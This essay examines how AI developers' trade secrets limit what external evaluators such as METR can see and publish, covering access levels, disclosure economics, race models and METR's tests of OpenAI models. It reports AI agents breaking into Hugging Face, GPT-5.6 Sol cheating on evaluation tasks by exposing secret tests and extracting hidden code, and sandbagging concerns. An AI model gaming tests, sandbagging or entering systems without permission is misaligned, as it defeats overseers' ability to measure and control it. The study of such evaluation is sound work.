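# Trade secrets and the disclosure of AI capabilities in cooperative evaluations

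## What an evaluation can reveal and why developers withhold it

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments, customers and the public want to know what these models can do, and in particular whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into computers. A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. For instance, the tester might give the model a set of hacking exercises and count how many it completes.

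Developers run many of these tests themselves. Because a company has an interest in its own results, they also bring in external evaluators, people or bodies outside the company who test its models or review its evidence. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is one, and Britain and the United States have government institutes that do similar work. A cooperative evaluation scheme is any arrangement in which a developer gives access or information to an evaluator, a government or a rival so that they can assess its models. Four companies took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic began to give a METR team access like an employee's in October 2026, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

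Companies often join cooperative evaluations voluntarily, so they have a large say in the terms. OpenAI, for example, has described the confidentiality and publication terms it uses with outside testers. Such terms exist largely to protect developers' trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer cannot undo a leak, and each additional evaluator who sees the secret makes a leak more likely.

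### What a test can expose

An evaluator can learn a great deal about how a developer built a model from the access needed to produce a good score, but the score alone reveals fairly little.

The most valuable thing is the model itself. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions, that it learned in training, and a rival or criminal who copied them would have the product without paying to train it. Evaluators rarely hold the weights, but they can sometimes work out facts about the model's architecture, or design. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points to a method that Nicholas Carlini and others published in 2024. A language model picks each word by scoring every word in its vocabulary, and some evaluators can see the scores. In its last step, the model multiplies an internal list of h numbers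 by a fixed matrix to produce V scores, where V is the size of the vocabulary and is usually much larger than h. Every list of scores therefore lies in an h-dimensional subspace of a V-dimensional space. Someone who collects enough lists can compute how many independent directions they span. That number is h, the model's width, which the developer may never have published.

Training methods and data are harder to infer from outside, so evaluators mostly learn about them by asking. If an evaluator knows that the training data included a lot of virology, it can guess what dangerous knowledge to test for. From the same information, a rival would learn something about how to assemble its own data, and a copyright owner might learn which developer to sue. Developers are guarded about these details. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a university index of company openness, lists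 both OpenAI's five largest sources of new human-generated data and the instructions it gives those sources as "Not disclosed".

Anthropic names compute, the amount of computation that goes into a model, as commercially sensitive. Suppose a new model is much better than the last one. A rival that learns training took ten times the computation knows it can probably get the same gain by buying more computation. If training took no more than before, the rival knows that someone has found a better method and that it is worth looking for. Investors would also like the figure, because it helps them estimate what the next model will cost.

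Developers often hide a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, from customers. Evaluators want this text because it helps show whether a model that failed a task was unable to do it or declined to. A rival could use the same text to train its own models.

In an update on its own security, METR (2026) sorts the company data it holds into four categories of increasing sensitivity. The first is published results, the second is unpublished work on public models, and the third is outputs from private models and anything that includes hidden chains of thought. The fourth covers architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents.

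Until a model is released, its release date can be as sensitive as its architecture, because a rival could bring its own launch forward and an investor could trade on the news. The same is true of the model's capabilities. METR (2026) describes precautions against even small leaks. Staff refer to each nonpublic model by an animal codename, and only the researchers working on its evaluation can see what it writes. METR warns them about calendar entries that show up on meeting-room displays, and about forecasting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. It also warns them against confirming that METR does *not* have access to something. If an evaluator regularly denied false rumours, people could infer that the ones it didn't deny were true.

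A model's weaknesses interest a different set of people. Tests of its safeguards turn up jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from ISED, Canada's federal industry department, says that full publication would amount to a "step-by-step adversarial playbook". That would help attackers but hardly benefit rivals. An internal incident, such as an AI agent getting into systems it had no permission to use, would mostly interest regulators and people with legal claims against the company. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer could train a model on them.

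### Reasons for withholding

Developers tend to explain their secrecy in a phrase, such as "commercially sensitive", that covers several different worries.

The plainest reason for withholding information is to prevent imitation. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote of protecting its "high value algorithmic secrets", and a competitor could copy such a method from a good enough description. Developers also have a broader worry about speeding up rivals, who can gain without copying anything. A rival that learns that an approach works, or that a leading company tried one and dropped it, may save months of experiments. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the risk of speeding up rivals as its reason for redacting passages before publication.

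Developers may withhold information because it would speed up their rivals. The selfish reason is that helping rivals costs the company money. The public-spirited reason is that it makes the whole field go faster, which worries people who think AI is already moving too fast. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, touched on both in a letter to the chair of a House of Commons committee. The letter describes the missing information as highly commercially sensitive and as something that could accelerate other developers, then refers to the call by Anthropic's chief executive to "pace the frontier". An outsider cannot easily tell which reason motivates the redactions, since both justify the same ones.

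A result can also show how a company compares with its competitors. METR lets its staff say that one company's model did better than another's on a particular kind of task if public information supports the claim. It asks them not to say, outside official communication, that a company "has nothing that comes close to this level of capability". A company could have reasons to hide either a lead, which might spur rivals to work harder, or a lag, which might worry investors and customers.

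Anthropic lists misuse as a separate concern, because some safety information could help malicious actors. The last reason for withholding information is exposure to lawsuits and bad press. Charnock and colleagues list reputational damage as a drawback of giving evaluators access, since the public might hear of worrying behaviour. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes a questionnaire that METR, Cotra's employer, sent to developers. METR had to tie each question to the risk of misaligned AI, so it could not ask open-ended ones, such as how the training process works in detail. The companies' contacts passed the answers to their superiors, lawyers and communications staff reviewed them, and METR received "a Very Official Response". Any large company would involve its lawyers, and this does not show that anyone was hiding something, but it is not obvious how review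 by communications staff helps protect an algorithm.

Only some of these worries are intellectual-property claims. The value of a trade secret has to come from other people not knowing it, and a training recipe fits that well. So does the knowledge that a promising method failed. A release date, or a score for an unreleased model, is confidential business information and may fit, although nobody invented anything. A jailbreak fits badly. The reason to hide it is the harm that strangers could do with it, and that reason would remain if the developer had no competitors at all. An embarrassing fact fits worst, because its secrecy protects the company from its customers, its regulators or a court, and a rival could build nothing with it. (Courts and AI statutes have their own tests for what counts.)

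An outsider who can't see the withheld material can judge only indirectly whether a developer has a real need for secrecy or wants to avoid embarrassment. One way is to ask what a competitor could do with the information. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies on safety, asked for the names, missions and rough technical headcount of their safety teams. One company replied that the matter was "company confidential". A headcount might help a rival's recruiters, but it probably wouldn't reveal a technique anyone could copy, and a company with a very small team would have had good reason to send the same reply.

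It also helps to check whether developers withhold everything about a subject or only certain answers. Cotra reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all stated that they did not use architectures in which a model thinks in "neuralese", an internal code that people cannot read as they can English. All four answered even though architecture is in METR's most sensitive category. They may have done so because a "no" reveals little, or because companies share reassuring facts more freely. One question cannot settle this, but a long list of questions and refusals might show a pattern.

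In a case from August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two, with the caveats that this estimate was more likely too high than too low and that a true figure above two was plausible. These caveats would be of little use to a rival who already had the public statement. They do make the statement look less settled, which a company might prefer to avoid, though a wish for brevity would also explain the omission.

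The reason for hiding a release date or an unreleased model's scores no longer applies once the model comes out, so a company needs a new reason to keep hiding them.

The best check is probably an outside reader who sees both the redacted and unredacted versions. Such a reader can say whether the missing passages would change the conclusion. Anthropic gave METR both versions of its draft summer 2025 risk report (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). METR (2026) also read the unredacted text of a later report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed the redactions in its public review. But the public has to trust the reader. White refused to give the Commons committee the unredacted text of METR's later assessment, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

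### Access levels

An evaluator with more access to a company could leak more, and evaluators have been asking for more access. Until recently they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, gives reasons why this is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

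Charnock and colleagues divide these requests into access to the model, information about it, and time. Access to the model can be black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model questions and reads its outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, including log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words), and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model (train it a little further on the evaluator's own data). White-box access opens the rest of the internals, so the evaluator can see and change the activations, which are the numbers that pass through the network as it handles a text, and can see the gradients, which show how the output would shift if those numbers or the weights changed. Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions of access,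 information and time into access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box queries; versions from during training; a version without harmlessness training; chains of thought; safety filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; control of how the model samples words; log-probabilities; the safety filters' responses | Activations, gradients and raw scores; fine-tuning towards the evaluator's own objective; the safety filters themselves |
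| Training data | Dangerous topics included; topics and sources excluded; subjects of fine-tuning and safety training | Nothing further | Detailed contents of the datasets; how the developer selected the data |
| Deployment | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions); tools and permissions | Non-public tool configurations; sampling settings | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
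| Developer's own tests | Assertions about the results | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | List of safeguards; design and performance of the filters | Nothing further | Filter thresholds; safety training data; access rules for staff |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

The levels are meant to fill a gap in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to what the code calls best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. AL1 might be enough for a minor update to an existing model, while AL3 might suit a model whose release depends on the result. This matching is their own interpretation, and they say the code allows others. Even AL1 involves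 more than some evaluators have had. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release got about a week. As far as Charnock and colleagues could tell, no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026.

Deeper access makes a test more rigorous. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in a thousand tries, and a tester wants to measure that rate to within about 10 per cent. With black-box access, the tester has to ask repeatedly and count. For a true rate p and n tries, the relative standard error is √((1−p)/(pn)), so with p = 0.001 and an error of 0.1, n is about 100,000. A tester with log-probabilities can add up the values for the words of that exact answer and get its probability in a single pass. But giving the tester this precision also means handing over the kind of numbers from which someone could compute the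 model's width.

The other methods are also both useful and risky. Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that a model's refusals had hidden, which gives a better idea of the worst it could do, but the data used would show an attacker how to do the same. Activations may help to show that a model is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, which is very hard to see from its answers alone. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, reasonably compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. But white-box access also makes it easier to reverse-engineer the model, conceivably down to some of its weights.

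Charnock and colleagues think that the danger is manageable and that developers can provide AL2 today. Evaluators can work on site or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Temporary accounts, logs and non-disclosure agreements can reduce much of the remaining risk, as they do in other industries. This seems right about theft of the weights but is less convincing about what evaluators learn, since an interface that returns log-probabilities still exposes what can be inferred from them. Charnock and colleagues also note that an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Tlaie and Farrell are more worried about remote testing and count states among the likely thieves. They would prefer on-site evaluation but consider it unfeasible for now.

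Evidence on how well evaluators keep secrets is limited, but METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In March, someone took a key for public models from a server that a researcher had set up and used roughly $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. In May, while attackers were probing its systems, METR accidentally left open a route into a database of unpublished results. The database was not supposed to hold anything sensitive, but it included some data from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR saw no sign that the attackers had used it and, as far as it can tell, nothing secret got out. METR uses codenames and runs mock interrogations for new staff, but it still had two near misses in three months. A developer could reasonably consider this when deciding whether to share more.

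### Who should be told what

Disclosure can vary by recipient, and ISED, writing for evaluators, distinguishes three groups. The public should get enough to understand a result without being able to misuse it. Trusted actors, such as governments and independent oversight bodies, can receive more under suitable controls. The developer may need the full findings, including vulnerabilities, to fix them. For a jailbreak, the public would get a general description, while the developer and perhaps a government institute would get the method itself. METR set out its own views on what outsiders need for visibility into frontier risk in a June 2025 piece, which its *Updates* page lists as "What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?".

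ISED's grounds for withholding information cover only dangerous content in test sets, attack methods, and test questions that could leak into training data. Commercial secrecy is not among them, and it would rarely need to be, because ISED wants evaluators to publish the purpose of a test, its method, the model's version and settings, the uncertainty in the result, and any conflict of interest. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* has a similar list, which includes the tools the model had and the methods testers used to draw out its abilities. Almost everything on both lists describes the test, so a developer could agree to publish all of it and reveal very little about how it trains its models.

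Disclosure becomes harder when evaluators want to explain a model's behaviour as well as measure it. After AI agents from OpenAI broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, METR proposed that independent researchers should investigate such incidents. The news site The Decoder reports that these researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They would also try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs. METR itself ranks this kind of information as the most sensitive.

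Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that as much of this evidence as possible should become public, a principle Cotra calls evidence transparency. Outside scientists could then form their own views and judge whether an evaluator had done a competent job. Cotra also wants developers to publish enough for rivals to copy their safety methods. Rivals find it socially and legally hard to share details in private, Cotra argues, so they learn about one another's safety work mainly from public reports, which are too thin for anyone to replicate the work described. Cotra's aim conflicts quite directly with Anthropic's practice of redacting what could help rivals. Both aims could be met if safety methods were separate from capability methods. They largely are for monitoring systems but often aren't for training, where the same process makes a model more capable and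 also changes how well it behaves. Cotra accepts that some redactions for intellectual property are unavoidable, and in the July essay conceded that complete openness about research would wipe out "ludicrously valuable IP" and much of the American lead over China.

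## Two economic models of disclosure between competitors

Developers mostly decide for themselves what to publish about their models, and economists have studied this kind of choice since around 1980. Models of voluntary disclosure predict when a seller who knows more than its buyers will tell them what it knows. Race models predict whether competitors building something dangerous take more or fewer risks once they know how far along the others are. A developer could have good reasons to publish its evaluation results under the first kind of model, but publishing them could still leave the world worse off under the second, because rivals also read the results.

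### Why silence looks like bad news

Suppose a seller knows exactly how good its product is and buyers don't. The seller may stay silent but can't lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses boxes of apples to explain why sellers of poor products can't pass for average by staying silent. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples. If the seller promises at least six on the label, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a box with no label is empty. A seller with any apples therefore does best to print the true number.

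Economists call this result unravelling. If sellers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and all of them are silent at first, buyers pay for the average, 0.5, so every seller above 0.5 gains by disclosing. The remaining silent sellers then average 0.25, so those above 0.25 disclose too, and this continues until all but the worst have disclosed.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can report them vaguely but not falsely. Buyers respond with "extreme skepticism" and assume that anything he leaves out is very unfavourable, so his best reply is to disclose everything.

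Both results need disclosure to be free and claims to be easy to check. In Grossman's model, buyers or a court can count the fruit after the sale, but nobody could check a promise that the product will make buyers happy. In Milgrom's model, buyers can also tell when the salesman is withholding information. Milgrom also considers buyers who can take in only some of the data, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable items and omits the rest. Similarly, a developer with fifty test scores, whose readers will look at only ten, could publish the ten most favourable without stating anything false.

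### What happens when disclosure has a cost

In practice, companies withhold plenty of information. Verrecchia (1983) explained this by assuming that disclosure has a cost, c, which could be the price of an audit or the harm from what competitors learn. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith's Stanford lecture notes, gives a simple version in which investors are indifferent to risk.

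Let a firm's quality x be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A firm that discloses gets a valuation of x and pays c, which leaves it with x − c. Investors value a silent firm at the average of all the silent firms. If the silent firms are those below some threshold t, that average is t/2. A firm exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way, so

t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

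At c = 0.3, firms with quality below 0.6 stay silent, and investors value each of them at 0.3. This undervalues a firm with quality 0.5, but disclosing would leave it with only 0.2 after the cost. If a confidential channel cuts c to 0.05, only firms below 0.1 stay silent. At c = 0.5, the threshold reaches 1 and no firm gains by disclosing, since even the best firm would be left with 0.5, the same value investors give a silent firm.

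For AI, the confidential channel might be an external evaluator who sees the evidence and publishes only a verdict. In the example, the channel raises the share of firms that disclose from 40 to 90 per cent. But firms with quality below 0.35 lose, because investors used to value them at 0.3 when they stayed silent and now either see their quality or assume that it is very low. Weaker developers may therefore be less keen on such schemes than stronger ones. The channel also works only if investors believe the verdict. If they don't, firms gain nothing from disclosing, even though it costs them little.

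Smith points out that disclosure doesn't change the average valuation, so firms as a group lose whatever they spend on it and would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. In the example, this loss averages 0.12 per firm at the higher cost and 0.045 at the lower one. Society may lose less, because competitors gain some of what a disclosing firm loses.

It's hard to say how large these costs are in reality. Liu-Watts estimates them from the earnings forecasts of ordinary companies, and finds a positive cost for only about two in ten of the firms that made any forecast. Among those with a positive cost, the median was about 2 per cent of the previous period's assets. An earnings forecast reveals much less than a training method would, so these estimates are probably a poor guide to what AI developers stand to lose.

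Firms may also stay silent when disclosure costs nothing, if investors aren't sure that they have anything to disclose. Smith attributes this idea to Dye (1985). If c = 0 and a quarter of firms have never run the test, firms that ran it and got less than 1/3 can stay silent and pass as untested. Half of the silent firms are then untested, with an average quality of 1/2, and the other half are hiding a result, with an average of 1/6, so investors value a silent firm at 1/3. This suggests that requiring every developer to run a test and confirm that it has done so could lead developers to disclose their results even if they didn't have to.

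Unreliable tests also make it easier to hide bad results. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a test is occasionally inconclusive, so a seller with a bad result stays silent to look like one with no clear result. In *Discretionary Disclosure*, Richardson (2001) recounts a related finding from Verrecchia's later work that firms disclose more when their information is more precise, because withholding it then harms them more.

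### Why AI evaluations fit badly

In the basic models, the seller always wants a higher valuation, and everyone in the audience agrees on what counts as good news. Neither assumption holds for a test of dangerous capabilities. If an AI model does very well on hacking exercises, investors may be pleased and regulators alarmed. If the developer withholds the score, a sceptical investor should suspect that the model is weak, while a sceptical regulator should suspect that it is dangerous. There is no single worst case for them both to assume, so the unravelling argument doesn't apply.

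Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which another party can harm the firm and is more likely to do so after good news. In some of the equilibria, firms disclose only moderate values. By analogy, a developer might publish only scores that are high enough to impress customers but not high enough to bring in a regulator.

Assuming a fixed cost of disclosure is also too simple when the harm comes from competitors. According to Smith, much depends on whether good news about one firm makes its rivals do less or more. News that a firm has found a cheaper way to produce something discourages rivals, so the firm is happy to share it and unravelling returns. News of strong demand for a product they all sell encourages rivals, so the firm keeps quiet. Smith classes progress in developing a technology with the news that discourages rivals. That seems doubtful for AI, where a lagging developer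 that sees a rival's high score might give up, but might equally learn that an approach works. Anthropic's worry about speeding up rivals assumes that such news encourages them.

Scores are also hard to verify, because they depend on the tools the model had and on how hard the testers worked to draw out its abilities. To reassure a regulator, a developer needs a *low* score on dangerous tasks, and it can get one by not trying very hard. Where quality is hard to check but failure is easy to see, Grossman suggests that the seller instead offer a warranty against breakdown. This could work for an AI product that is supposed to be reliable, but it would do little about catastrophes, where the damage could far exceed what any company can pay.

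### When knowing about rivals makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) considers how disclosure could endanger everyone, not just the firm's own profits. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

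A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, ability matters much more than skimping on safety, because a team gains at most one point by dropping all its precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own, under each of three conditions. The conditions work as follows with two teams.

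- **No information.** Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Both teams choose the same safety, µ/(2e), or 1 if that is lower.
- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability, x, and chooses safety x/(1 + e), up to 1. A weak team cuts corners because it will probably lose otherwise. A strong team will probably win anyway, so it has more reason to make sure that its AI works.
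- **Public information.** Both teams know both capabilities, and the leader's safety depends on the gap between them, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by going below s − Δ. It would rather lose as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which means that s is at most Δ/e. The leader can therefore afford safety of Δ/e, up to 1. If the teams are almost level, it can afford hardly any.

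Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (e = 1), µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| High enmity (e = 1), µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Lower enmity (e = 0.5), µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

With private information, a winner takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. With public information, the winner takes large risks whenever the top two teams are close in capability, however strong they are. As µ grows, the risk therefore falls roughly as 1/µⁿ for n teams under private information, but only as 1/µ under public information.

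The last row of the table shows the opposite effect, because a laggard that can see it is behind, and doesn't much mind the leader winning, has little reason to cut corners. The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* states without qualification that more knowledge means more danger, but the body of the paper notes this exception.

The zeros depend on teams not knowing even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was nearly true in 2013, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now test their models constantly, so the relevant comparison is between private and public information.

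### When knowing about rivals makes a race safer

In *Racing to the Precipice* the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption. They keep most of the rest, but with two states as the competitors, and let luck play a part. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

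e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is now the usual mathematical constant and m is the *decisiveness* of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when m = 1, 65 per cent when m = 6 and over 99 per cent when m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the earlier one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness (m) is high. In their main example, with enmity of 0.9 and µ = 1.44, it's safer for the states to know each other's capabilities when m is below 6. When two states are tied, a small gain in score raises the chance of winning at a rate of m/4, so a fall in m quickly makes corner-cutting less worthwhile. Under private information, a state doesn't know whether it is in a close race, and its behaviour changes more slowly as m falls. Public information also keeps its main benefit,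 which is that states that are far behind can see this and stop competing so hard.

The paper illustrates the argument with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in October 1957, was a public demonstration by a rival only slightly ahead, and it also set off a race. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s, and its rivals didn't respond with programmes of their own.

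These single cases fit the model but don't test it. The missile case is still useful because the problem was a claim that nobody could check. The Soviet Union had strong reasons to exaggerate, and the unravelling models rule out exaggeration by assumption. A verified count of Soviet missiles might have prevented the build-up.

Whether AI development is decisive in this sense is unclear. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect low decisiveness in new fields and early research, and high decisiveness when a technology refines an existing one or the race is near its end. New AI models often refine earlier ones, which points to high decisiveness. But several companies sell comparable models at the same time, and it's hard to identify a finish line after which the leader has won. High decisiveness would be a reason to share results with an evaluator but not with rivals. If decisiveness is low, rivals should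 probably see them too.

Both race models also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption and find that the more the loser's precautions matter, the less safety both sides choose, because each gets less of the benefit of its own care. This version seems closer to AI, where a company in third place can still release a dangerous model.

A bigger limitation is that capability is fixed before either race begins. Disclosure can show a rival its relative position but can't help it improve, so the models leave out the imitation and acceleration that developers give as reasons for secrecy. The competitors also don't choose what to reveal, which Emery-Xu and colleagues list as a subject for future work. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models knowledge transfer as a bargain in which the laggard agrees not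 to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides can have an interest in keeping this pact without anyone to enforce it, but when the rewards for being ahead are high, that depends on how far apart they are.

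## METR's tests of OpenAI models under non-disclosure agreements

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that limits what someone who receives confidential information may pass on. In the simple disclosure model, a company can lose less from openness by showing its evidence to an evaluator who publishes only a verdict, provided that outsiders believe the verdict. METR has tested OpenAI's models under NDAs since 2023. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found in its early work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. By August 2025 it was able to publish its own report on GPT-5, and it published another on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI reviewed both reports before publication, and both rely partly on evidence that readers can't see.

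### GPT-5

METR spent three weeks testing the reasoning version of GPT-5 before its release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, OpenAI gave METR all the key background information it asked for and let it read the model's chains of thought in some tests. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that it gave outside testers early checkpoints (versions saved before the model was final) as well as launch candidates.

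METR considered three dangers. The model might speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, it might mislead them about its abilities or sabotage their work, or it might gain enough resources to keep running without human help. METR tentatively judged all three unlikely. It added that this would probably remain true of a better model, as long as the improvement was no greater than that from OpenAI's earlier model o3 to GPT-5.

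These conclusions rested mainly on the model's time horizon. METR estimates how long a set of software tasks takes skilled people, has the model attempt them, and fits a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50 per cent. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. METR thought GPT-5's time horizon was far below what any of the three dangers would require.

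The margin for a better model matters because the tests came late. METR noted that these dangers can arise before launch, so if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testers finished only after it had deployed the model broadly inside the company. The tests were therefore more useful for forecasting the next model's risks than for checking this one.

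### The assurance checklist

A modest score has several possible explanations. The model may really be unable to do the longer tasks, or it may be hiding what it can do. OpenAI may have tools that make the model much stronger and that METR doesn't have. More testing can only partly settle this, so METR sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", a set of written questions about how it had trained the model and what its own researchers knew. The system card summarises the answers:

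| How METR's results could mislead | What OpenAI asserted |
|---|---|
| Training gave the model a reason to hide information | OpenAI did not artificially suppress relevant capabilities. No training put direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its chain of thought. |
| The model is far better than earlier ones at sandbagging or sabotage | The measured capabilities fit the trend expected from the growth in training compute. OpenAI had no particular reason to think the chains of thought were harder to monitor than METR assumed. |
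| OpenAI's researchers have evidence that METR lacks | OpenAI knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results, and of no techniques or internal tools that would drastically improve performance. |

The answer about compute shows how this can work without much disclosure. METR needs to know whether the model is much more capable than the amount of compute OpenAI used would predict, because an unexpected jump would make it less safe to reason from earlier models. OpenAI can answer that in a sentence without revealing the amount, which a rival would like to know. Similarly, a company that says it did not train against the chain of thought reveals very little about what it did train on.

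According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the checklist made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. But METR had no independent way to check the answers. When it used a longer version of the checklist in November 2025 for a later OpenAI coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it wrote that it had "not independently verified these statements" and was assuming that they were true. To verify them, METR would have needed to inspect training runs and internal records, which are among the things OpenAI most wants to protect.

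There is still some reason to believe the answers, because many employees know how a company trained its model and a lie to an evaluator could come out. That risk protects less against honest mistakes, since whoever fills in the form at a large company may not know about every training run.

The exact wording of the assurances also matters. An assurance that there was no "direct" pressure on the chain of thought does not rule out indirect pressure, such as training on final answers that also changes how the model reasons. The GPT-5 summary states that OpenAI knew of no techniques that would drastically improve performance, whereas the Codex-Max summary states that OpenAI had *shared* any such techniques with METR, which could be true whether or not there were any.

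In its evaluation of Codex-Max, METR wanted an upper bound on the time horizon that OpenAI's models could reach over the next six months. It projected the past trend forward and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using a similar model internally for 60 days before release. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, which METR rounded up to 20 hours. The checklist entry on whether these assumptions were reasonable reads, in full, "OpenAI shared confidential information related to our assumptions." METR chose the 60 days before it saw this information and was more confident in the 20-hour bound afterwards. Readers can check the projection but have to trust METR's judgment that the assumptions were reasonable.

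OpenAI's review also took some material out of the GPT-5 report. Sato, who works at METR, listed the redactions in an online comment:

- further details of the assurance checklist, and its specific language
- some longer extracts from the model's chains of thought
- some context about an interim report that METR gave OpenAI on 1 August, six days before the system card came out

Sato, who had seen both versions, wrote that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone, and thought it reasonable for OpenAI to review a public report of this kind. The checklist remains a problem because the public has only a paraphrase of it, and a single word can change what the company has promised.

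### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safety restrictions. It also provided the model's raw chains of thought and a guide to setting up Codex, the software in which its models work as coding agents. In place of the old checklist, OpenAI updated its answers to key claims from the questionnaire METR had written for its joint report on four companies. It also shared benchmark scores and descriptions of internal incidents.

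This time the main measurement failed. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon therefore depended on how METR counted these attempts:

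| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model. For Codex-Max, seven months earlier, the same choice had changed the estimate only from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. METR didn't consider any of the three new figures a robust measurement.

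METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and that it fell short of "Critical", the top level for self-improvement in OpenAI's own risk policy. METR based these conclusions on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and the other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. Its verdict on GPT-5 had relied on its own measurement, with OpenAI's answers as support. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave its measurement little weight, so the verdict depended much more on the company's evidence.

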